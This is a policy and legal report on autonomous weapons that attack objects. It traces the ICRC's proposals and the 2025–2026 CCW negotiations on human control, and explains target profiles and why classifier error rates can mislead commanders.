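# Design and Use Rules for Autonomous Weapons That Do Not Target People, and How to Verify Human Control

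## How sensor-triggered weapons work and why some would be permitted

An autonomous weapon, once activated, uses sensor data to identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Examples include landmines, guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, and some of the drones that circle over a battlefield until an enemy radar switches on. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Many proposals would ban certain autonomous weapons and permit the rest under conditions. These conditions would limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and how many attacks it may carry out. They would also require supervision, testing and user training. Their purpose is to keep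 the weapon under human control, which in practice means that a person can foresee what it will do and restrain it.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, also defines autonomous weapons broadly. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, applies the term to mines as well as to far more complex machines. The paper excludes drones that only steer themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a commander.

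### From activation to strike

One sensor-triggered weapon is a loitering munition that destroys air-defence radars. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead inside. Before launch, a person sets the mission parameters. One is the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, which here is the radio emissions of a certain type of radar. The others are the search area, the time allowed for the search and the number of engagements, meaning single applications of force against one target. This munition can carry out only one engagement because it destroys itself in the attack. Once the person activates it, the aircraft circles over the area while its software compares each signal it receives with the profile. When a signal matches, the aircraft dives on the source.

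Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, called this sequence the "sensor-analysis-force process" in the discussion paper *Target Profiles* (2019). He used it to distinguish two ways of applying force. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", firing at a spot where it has concluded the enemy is. The user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what" by describing a kind of thing, and the place and time of the strike depend on where and when something fitting that description turns up. The description, or target profile, can be very crude. In Moyes's example of a pressure mine, it is a weight, about 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 for an anti-vehicle one. A loaded farm cart would set off the anti-vehicle mine just as an armoured car would, and users of any target profile have to allow for some difference between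 what fits the profile and what they intend to hit.

A person who launches a radar-hunting munition does not know which radar will attract it, when that radar will switch on, or whether it will be in an empty field or beside a block of flats. The ICRC says users "do not choose, and likely will not know" what will trigger a strike. A gunner may have bad intelligence about a place but has at least chosen it. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time before it stops. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

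Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins in such a case. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. The ICRC still holds this view. The timing matters because many of the legal duties that protect civilians apply to attacks, and only people can fulfil them. If the attack began at detection, no person would be making decisions when it began.

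### Weapons already in service

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, on a ship in 1980. According to the US Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. As SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) explains, an object fits the gun's target profile if it is coming closer, its path will take it into the ship, and its speed is between lower and upper limits that the crew can adjust. SIPRI found little published information on how navies set such guns, but assumed that crews normally let them fire on their own while a person watches and can abort. Ammunition also limits how long the gun can fire, since its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute.

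Weapons of this kind are common. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems in 2017. Some armoured vehicles carry a smaller version, the active protection system, which fires at incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. These systems are autonomous because they must react quickly. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, and no crew member could approve a shot in that time. The crew can switch the system off but can hardly ever control a particular shot.

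Loitering munitions search for their targets, which makes them harder to classify. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, links this difficulty to the number and variety of civilians and objects on land. It reports that many current models therefore require an operator to approve the strike. Munitions that home in on radar emissions can attack without this approval. The usual example is Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which needs no human input after launch to find and attack a radar, according to the unsigned online profile *Harpy*.

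According to a short survey of military practice in the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of them where there are no civilians, or take measures such as barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are stationary, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time, although the crew of an armoured vehicle with an active protection system supervises it only in a loose sense. The ICRC acknowledges that mines are the major exception to this pattern. But the survey gives no counts of weapons or missions, and the ICRC lists trends away from these limits, including swarms, AI in targeting and a wider range of targets. By June 2026, the ICRC was warning in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons were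 "spreading fast". The survey is therefore better evidence that armed forces can work within such limits than that they will continue to do so.

Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, give three reasons why the older defensive systems caused so little alarm. The gun stays in one place, so its user knows roughly where it will apply force. The user is close by, notices when circumstances change and can switch the gun off. The target profile is simple enough for the user to know what might trigger the gun.

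Other weapons lack some of the features on this list. A mine has a fixed location and one of the simplest profiles, but nobody stays beside it, and it can remain active long after the soldiers who laid it have gone. The radar-hunting munition also has a simple profile, but it moves, and its user may be far from where it strikes. The features appear to protect people only in combination. A ship's gun has all of them and operates at sea, where SIPRI considers the risk of hitting the wrong thing lower than on land.

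### Three legal rules that depend on context

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Its duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether those people can still follow three of its rules.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This last condition is hard to apply with a sensor that measures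 shape or heat, because the reading may stay much the same when an object's status changes. A civilian lorry is a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front, and a house occupied by troops stops being one after they move out.

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Boulanin and colleagues point out that neither quantity is easy to measure and that no fixed ratio connects them, so someone has to make a value judgement. Both quantities also change over time. The flats beside a radar may be full or empty, and the radar matters more on the night of an air raid than a week later. The ICRC accepts that when several munitions attack radars as part of one assault on an air-defence network, the user may judge the military advantage of each strike in the context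 of the whole assault. The user still has to estimate the civilian harm around a radar whose position is unknown.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those responsible to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the situation, and the duty continues after launch. The ICRC therefore holds that neither advance instructions nor a self-deactivation mechanism, which makes the weapon harmless after a set time or event, is enough on its own to meet the duty. A commander may even have to choose a different weapon if one is available that would let a person intervene before the strike.

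Experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC brought together in Stockholm in June 2019 disagreed about whether better technology could take over these judgements. Some thought engineers might one day design weapons that overcome the difficulties, which would make the state of technology the only limit on autonomy. Others thought the law requires a person's judgement however capable the machine becomes. Boulanin and colleagues report that both groups agreed that, as a practical minimum, users should control the weapon's settings, the environment in which it operates and their own interaction with it. States can therefore write conditions of use without first settling what machines will be able to do.

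### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the rules would prohibit certain types of autonomous weapon and strictly regulate all others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The approach has wide support, including from 55 states that endorsed a combination of prohibitions and regulation in a 2023 joint statement cited by Kayser and Pletsch. According to the ICRC, the approach also underlies the "rolling text", successive drafts by the chair of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, whose wording states have continued to dispute.

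The ICRC's version would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A user who cannot tell what will set a weapon off cannot direct it at a specific military objective, as the law requires. The ICRC expects this second ban to cover weapons whose machine-learning software changes how they select targets after an attack has begun. All other autonomous weapons fall into the second tier. A March restatement by the ICRC (2026) would limit these weapons by type of target, duration, scale and area, and would keep them out of places where civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also impose duties such as supervising the weapon effectively and having a means of deactivating it in time.

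The case for treating people and objects differently starts from how long a legal judgement about each stays true. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will very probably still be one in six hours, so the user's judgement at activation should still hold at the strike. A person's status can change within seconds. The law forbids attacks on a soldier who is wounded, unconscious or surrendering, but the ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands could resemble, to a sensor, one bringing a rifle up to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states read it as surrender and others as a wish to talk. The ICRC also gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief means to help the enemy, the theft counts as taking part in hostilities and the thief loses protection for as long as it lasts. A thief who acts for private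 gain stays protected, but no target profile could distinguish the two motives.

There are moral reasons too. Kayser and Pletsch argue that choosing human targets from a simplified representation, with no person exercising moral agency in each case, undermines human dignity, and that bias in AI and facial recognition would further harm already disadvantaged groups. Boulanin and colleagues mention mercy. A soldier can decline to shoot even where the law would allow it, and a weapon that fires whenever its sensors find a match removes that choice unless a supervisor has time to intervene.

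Precedent also supports the distinction. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans mines that a person sets off, but no such ban exists for anti-vehicle mines. Military practice is mostly consistent with the distinction too. SIPRI found only three models of robotic sentry gun, the type of weapon most obviously aimed at people, all from Israel or South Korea. Boulanin and colleagues reported in 2020 that a person made the decision to fire these guns.

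The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is not clean, because tanks have crews, who can be wounded or want to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the ethical concerns could extend to people inside or near an object under attack. A strict version of the moral argument, which requires human reasoning behind every use of force, would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack unoccupied military targets such as missiles and drones. The legal argument supports the distinction better, because the status of a warship or a radar lasts longer than that of a person. But the status of lorries, houses and bridges can also change, so the legal argument does not justify permitting attacks on all objects. For this reason, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

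### Where control can act

For the weapons that would remain lawful, Boulanin and colleagues sort the possible measures by the thing they act on.

| Kind of control | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Narrow target types, bounds on area and time, limits on the number and type of munitions, fail-safe mechanisms |
| Limits on the environment | Use only where there are no civilians, or barriers, warnings and exclusion zones that keep them out |
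| Human-machine interaction | Supervision during the attack, the ability to intervene and deactivate, training |

The scheme is useful mainly because one kind of control can make up for weakness in another. When many missiles attack a ship at once, people are too slow to supervise each shot, so the limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to be tighter. If an enemy might jam a drone's radio link, its user cannot count on calling it back, so a narrow target type and a fail-safe mechanism matter more. In a town, where nobody can keep civilians out, the user needs strict limits on area and time as well as live supervision. Landmines show the risk of relying almost entirely on control of the environment. Armies fenced minefields and put up signs, but these measures did not do enough to protect civilians.

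Boulanin and colleagues propose a two-part standard for deciding whether a given combination is enough. Users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and they must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. The standard comes from legal and ethical analysis, past practice and the Stockholm workshop, where participants worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air and found that no combination suited every scenario. It contains no figures, so it does not specify how many hours a munition may circle or how large its search area may be.

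## What the current texts require and who disputes them

No treaty yet sets conditions of use for autonomous weapons as a class. The closest text is a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument" that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November, states gave themselves two more years to work on rules but did not decide whether those rules would be legally binding. Most of the dispute is over how specific the conditions should be and whether they should be binding. The ICRC wants strict, binding limits. A December 2025 draft included looser versions of several of these limits, all worded as recommendations, and negotiators had dropped at least one by the following summer.

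### The ICRC's limits

For weapons that fall outside its two bans, the ICRC proposes four groups of limits:

- **Targets:** only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.
- **Time, area and scale:** limits on how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many engagements it can carry out.
- **Situations:** use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
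- **Supervision:** a person can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and, where appropriate, deactivate it.

Only the supervision requirement is qualified. It applies "to the maximum extent feasible", and where supervision is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. Without the qualifier, the rule would outlaw any munition that cannot receive a recall signal.

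Each limit reduces the number of possible strikes that the user has to judge before activation. The ICRC derives the limits from existing IHL. But it accepts that states disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons, and cites this disagreement as a reason for a treaty.

In August 2026 the ICRC assessed the GGE's July draft report against these proposals. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC endorsed the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but objected that it contained no ban on weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed a clause to fill each gap.

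One clause would ban developing or using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. Besides its concerns about battlefield use, the ICRC fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

The other clause would restore the restriction on targets by ruling out objects whose status may change before the strike, such as the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The ICRC did not propose a clause keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, although its treaty proposal still includes that limit.

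### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what states were discussing before the final year's cuts. LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the GGE's name for the weapons. The draft has five parts, which diplomats call boxes. Paragraph 6 of Box III holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

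- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Users can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
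- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

The choice of verb decides how much each provision would demand if states turned the draft into a treaty unchanged.

| Provision | Duty | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Box III, paragraphs 1–3 | No use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit; no attacks on civilians | "prohibited" |
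| Box III, paragraph 4 | No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with narrow exceptions | "shall" |
| Box III, paragraph 6 | Human judgement and control | "is needed" |
| Box III, paragraph 7 | The five control measures | "should" |
| Box III, paragraph 8 | Taking the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use | "must" |
| Box IV | Legal review, testing, training, measures against bias and automation bias | "should" |
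| Box V, paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 | Individual accountability, suppression of violations, internal investigation of incidents | "must" |
| Box V, paragraph 3 | Understandable interfaces, guidance and training | "should" |

Mandatory wording is mostly used for duties that states already have, such as the duty not to attack civilians. Nearly every provision that would change what an engineer or a commander does uses "should". Paragraph 8 makes these recommendations only slightly more binding, because a state can take a measure into account and then decide against it.

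Box IV's wording on legal review is weaker than existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already obliges states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, but Box IV lists reviews among the things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". In a statement to the GGE on 4 March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to delete that phrase so that the whole box could become the basis for legal rules.

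The draft also falls short of the ICRC's proposals in substance. The words "and/or" would let a state rely on a self-destruct timer alone even where a person could feasibly have kept the ability to intervene, whereas the ICRC would accept this only where intervention was not feasible. No clause requires states to keep the weapons away from civilians. The phrase "military objects" is loose. The usual legal term, "military objective", can include the bus in the ICRC's example. The ICRC reads "military objects" as covering only military objectives by nature, but a state could argue for a wider meaning. The draft also lacks outside verification, since it leaves investigations to each state and makes exchanges about legal reviews voluntary.

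### The final session

The July draft dropped the restriction on targets. At the GGE's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed new wording for the remaining paragraphs on human control. The machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate that followed.

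One proposal changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the original phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might come to mean a machine controlling itself. Belgium recalled that states that had first asked for "meaningful human control" had already conceded ground by accepting the original phrase.

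The words that introduce the list of measures mattered more. The ICRC argued that every measure on the list is necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. Bangladesh feared that terms such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Israel wanted the text to treat the measures as tools to use where appropriate, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Norway praised the chair's version for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That ambiguity helped states with opposite views accept the same sentence, but it left unclear whether they had to take the listed measures.

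States also disagreed over individual measures. The chair's version dropped the reference to the number of engagements, which Denmark welcomed. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored, and Norway argued that limiting how many attacks a weapon can make before someone reauthorises it keeps the results close to what the commander intended. China wanted to cut more than the chair had, keeping only the reference to types of target and removing scale, duration and area.

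Israel and Belgium both criticised the clause on mission parameters. Israel thought it would obstruct lawful updates made within preset limits without anyone acting in real time. Belgium thought it was too weak because it did not specify which human had to authorise a change, so an employee of the manufacturer who had no part in the operation might do so.

### What states adopted

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the evening of 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states supported the agreement.

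In den Bosch summarised the result a few days later at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, where member states would decide what to do with it. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise this control and lists relevant measures. The word order is thus the one Israel had favoured, and the description of the law matches an American proposal.

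A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 use "must", according to another machine-made transcript from the United Nations. Türkiye did not present the list as complete, but paragraph 36, on control measures, is not on it, so those measures probably still lack a clear mandatory verb. The list does include paragraph 37, on legal reviews, so that duty appears to have changed from "should" in December to "must".

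The restriction to military objects appears to have been dropped. The July draft omitted it, the ICRC was still asking for its return during the final session, and the chair's summary mentions neither it nor a ban on weapons that target people. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep paragraph 36 and to adopt the draft unchanged or strengthened. It judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

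Paragraph 25, which describes the weapons the report covers, changed as well. The December draft used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. As Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the adopted version refers instead to components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they might well be operating together. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, a state may have to legally review sensors and software that only might contribute to an autonomous attack.

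The new paragraph also specifies that the engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life". Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A radar-hunting munition would therefore be covered if its warhead can kill the radar's crew. Without the chair's statement, the phrase could seem to exclude weapons designed to destroy objects, such as a gun that shoots down missiles.

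Another part of the chair's explanation may matter more for weapons aimed at objects. Paragraph 25 distinguishes a set of potential targets from a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they instead give the weapon a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, the weapon is covered. A munition sent against one identified tank column therefore appears not to be covered, even if its software chooses which tank to hit. An important question in later negotiations could become how closely the attackers must have identified the column, and how long before the strike.

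### The case for new law and the case against

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. It also found 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The 76 states supported versions of the text from between May 2025 and the start of the final session, before the last changes.

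Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine, and that more discussion without a commitment to negotiate will not bring states closer together. The campaign asked for a negotiating mandate limited to one year. It also argued that negotiators who concentrate on compliance with IHL can lose sight of the wider question of what role people should have in the use of force, a criticism that applies to the ICRC's approach as much as to the GGE's. A weapon might satisfy every rule on civilian harm and still kill soldiers without anyone having decided to kill them, which is why the campaign insists on a ban on weapons that target people.

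Other states consider existing IHL sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Israel also holds that current law is enough. Australia does not go as far, but it treats human control as a means of complying with the law, not as a separate obligation.

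Their best argument is that the law regulates the effects of an attack, and that controlling those effects takes different measures for different weapons. The ICRC itself agrees that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, only control over its effects. In the debate recorded by the United Nations, Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can recall it, and that software on board an autonomous weapon might be able to abort an attack later than an operator could. A rigid rule could therefore prohibit weapons that protect people or prevent mistakes.

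This is a strong objection to continuous supervision, but a much weaker one to limits that people set beforehand. A ship's gun that can fire faster than its crew can react can still have a narrow target profile and a fixed location. Norway also disputed Singapore's reading, and took the Irish proposal to mean that whenever the law calls for a judgement, the person making it must be able to apply the result to the weapon. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, since a commander may take all possible care before launch and still have no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

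At the session, Israel and Norway also interpreted IHL differently, which suggests that existing law does not settle the matter. Israel said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use of a weapon. Norway said that a determination made before activation will not always be enough, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require a new assessment when circumstances change. A treaty could resolve the disagreement only if its drafters chose one answer, but in September they preferred wording that both sides could accept.

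The United States only partly agrees with the states that want no further detail. It told the GGE that the rules on attacks always require three measures: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It also found one of the chair's phrases too weak, because the law requires more than the ability to limit a weapon's effects. But it wanted deactivation and intervention qualified by "to the extent feasible", and it rejected the phrase "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on the operation of weapons. In its view, a weapon should stop working, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for.

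US policy already contains some of the limits under discussion. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with their commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases.

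The directive neither bans weapons that target people nor restricts targets to military objectives by nature. Its limits on time and area, which resemble those in the GGE's December draft, are mandatory within the department. But the department can rewrite the directive, and no other state can hold the United States to it.

Türkiye joined the consensus with conditions that limit the report's effect. In its recorded view, the elements create no new legal obligations, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL, and each "must" applies to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go. The argument has some legal merit. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and a report by a group of experts cannot impose the protocol's duties on it. The GGE's mandate was also to draft elements without prejudging the nature of the instrument. On Türkiye's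 reading, however, even the stronger wording on legal reviews adds nothing for a state that had no duty to conduct them before. Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which outsiders might want to examine to check compliance.

### Whether "human control" is too vague to be law

The United States has argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges" of autonomous weapons. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, develops the objection in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Zamani traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 British policy paper, which used it both for something a government should ensure in individual attacks and as a test for which weapons it should not develop. Later writers have treated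 it as a moral principle, a test of how people and machines interact, and a way of complying with the law, and armed forces have no established meaning for it.

A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General collected the components of human control that states had proposed, including the ability to limit a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation and to interrupt or deactivate it. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal duties with technical specifications and applies them to very different systems. A munition that nobody can recall may raise few problems of responsibility, because a person chose to launch it. Software that takes over the work of a military planning staff is harder to assess, and the list leaves unclear whether states would have to ban it or only add an off switch. Zamani concludes that human control works better as a principle for organising legal reviews and safeguards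 than as a test for battlefield decisions.

Supporters of the GGE's text can reply that the measures supply the content that the phrase lacks. The December draft partly supports this reply. A munition plainly departs from the draft if it has no limit on its engagements or can redraw its own search area, and a lawyer can establish either fact without a theory of what makes control meaningful. But the draft does not specify how short a limit on duration must be. A munition that may search for thirty minutes has such a limit, and so does one that may search for twelve hours. The ICRC told the GGE that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time, and offered this as a reason why states could accept them as mandatory.

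Open standards are common in the law of war. The proportionality rule, for example, sets no numerical threshold, yet commanders have to apply it. Ukraine told the GGE that leaving control undefined could be a deliberate choice, but also warned that some states might exploit the lack of a definition. The comparison with proportionality is limited, though, because nobody disputes that the ban on disproportionate attacks is binding.

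The list of measures therefore answers much of the objection that "human control" is too vague, but only if states must follow it. Many of the states that raise this objection also opposed making the list mandatory, and some of them tried to remove its most precise items. The American directive is structured like the text they criticised. Its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more exact than "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the directive gives it content through requirements on design, time, area and approval. The vagueness of such phrases is a good reason to specify concrete duties, but a poor reason to leave those duties optional.

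### The Review Conference's decision

The September report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudice to later discussions and decide by consensus how the GGE should continue its work. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues still open after the final session. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

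On 21 November 2026, governments at the conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, November 2026). They left open whether the text would be legally binding. The timetable is much shorter than the five-year path to a non-binding agreement that the United States had proposed. Supporters of a treaty did not get the commitment they had sought.

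If the new talks fail, states that want binding rules can use another procedure. Stop Killer Robots explains that Article 8 of the CCW lets one or more states propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the convention may attend. The 70 parties that had backed negotiations by early September would be enough, but not all of them had said they would negotiate without the major military powers. A protocol also binds only the states that join it.

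## Limiting what the weapon may attack

In July 2026, the restriction on targets disappeared from the GGE's text. An early 2025 version was more precise and would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, according to a briefing note by Article 36 (2025). Supporters of that limit will have to argue for it again in the new talks.

The limit on what a weapon may attack determines how hard it is for the weapon to tell targets from other objects. Few things resemble an incoming missile on a ship's radar, but an army lorry can look exactly like a civilian one.

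### How designers build a target profile

A designer has to express an intention, such as destroying enemy tanks, in quantities that a sensor can measure. Article 36's *Target Profiles* lists several used in existing weapons: weight for many landmines, heat and shape for some anti-armour munitions, sound for certain torpedoes, and radar signature for some systems that shoot down missiles. The weapon attacks whatever produces the specified pattern of readings, whether or not it is the intended target.

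When a weapon identifies targets by a single physical signature, its user can work out in advance what it might attack by mistake. Someone who launches a radar-hunting munition can look up which other radars transmit on the same frequencies and who operates them. The crew of a ship whose gun fires at fast, closing objects can foresee that it might fire at a friendly aircraft flying towards the ship. Some signatures are so specific that few other objects would match them. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships. Such a weapon may miss some targets, since a ship with a damaged propeller may sound different. Less specific signatures match more unintended objects, and weapons that use them may need stricter control over where they operate.

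To build an image classifier, engineers instead collect many pictures, label the ones that show tanks, and run a training procedure that adjusts the software's numerical settings until its scores agree with the labels. In use, the software scores each new image, and the weapon treats any score above a chosen threshold as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the weapon miss more tanks.

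A trained classifier has no written rule for what a tank looks like, so a user cannot read its target profile and think of exceptions. According to Article 36, the things that such software mistakes for targets may not resemble them in any way a person would notice. A commander can expect a tractor to set off a weapon that reacts to hot engines, but a classifier might react to a bus shelter or a pattern of shadows, and nobody would find out without testing.

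Commanders need to know everything in the area that could trigger a strike, including things nobody wants to hit, though Article 36 does not expect them to know the sensor values in a profile. They depend on testers to identify these unintended triggers. Suppose a weapon detects the heat shape of vehicle engines in general, but its makers test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. That claim would be consistent with every test result but dangerously misleading, because the weapon could also attack other vehicles.

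The ICRC lists four things that have to go right: the profile must describe a military objective, the sensor must measure accurately, the software must trigger the strike correctly, and the munition must hit what the software selected. A manufacturer's recognition rate covers at most the sensor and the software.

### Why a good error rate is not enough

Suppose, using invented figures, that a profile detects 95% of tanks and falsely matches 1% of civilian vehicles. A commander considers using the weapon in a town with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, or in open country with 10 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles. If the weapon scans each vehicle once, the average results are as follows.

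| | Town | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks matched | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles matched | 20 | 0.5 |
| Share of matches that are tanks | 32% | 95% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 99.0% | 98.3% |

The share of matches that are correct is dT / (dT + fC), where T is the number of tanks, C the number of civilian vehicles, d the detection rate and f the false-match rate. Only C differs between the two places, but the higher C in the town makes two thirds of the matches there wrong, while nearly all matches in the other place are correct. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. It is slightly higher in the town, because almost every vehicle there is civilian and the software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly.

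Better software could help, but for 95% of matches in the town to be tanks, the false-match rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.025%, or one civilian vehicle in 4,000. If the tanks drive off before the weapon arrives, only the 20 false matches remain.

Article 36 notes that when a munition can strike only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. In the town, a munition that attacked one of its matches at random would hit a civilian vehicle about two times in three.

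IHL sets no minimum share of correct matches. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers, for example, where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, or without knowing whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger them. By this standard, using the weapon in the town is plainly indiscriminate.

The 95% figure makes open country look like an easier case than it is. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 civilian vehicles matches is still about 40%. An accuracy figure alone cannot show that a use is lawful. A commander would also have to know whether the civilian vehicles are likely to have people in them, how many strikes the weapon can make, and whether another available weapon would let a person check each match. A low share of correct matches can be acceptable if the false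 ones are harmless, as when a ship's gun fires at debris over an empty sea.

### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar conditions

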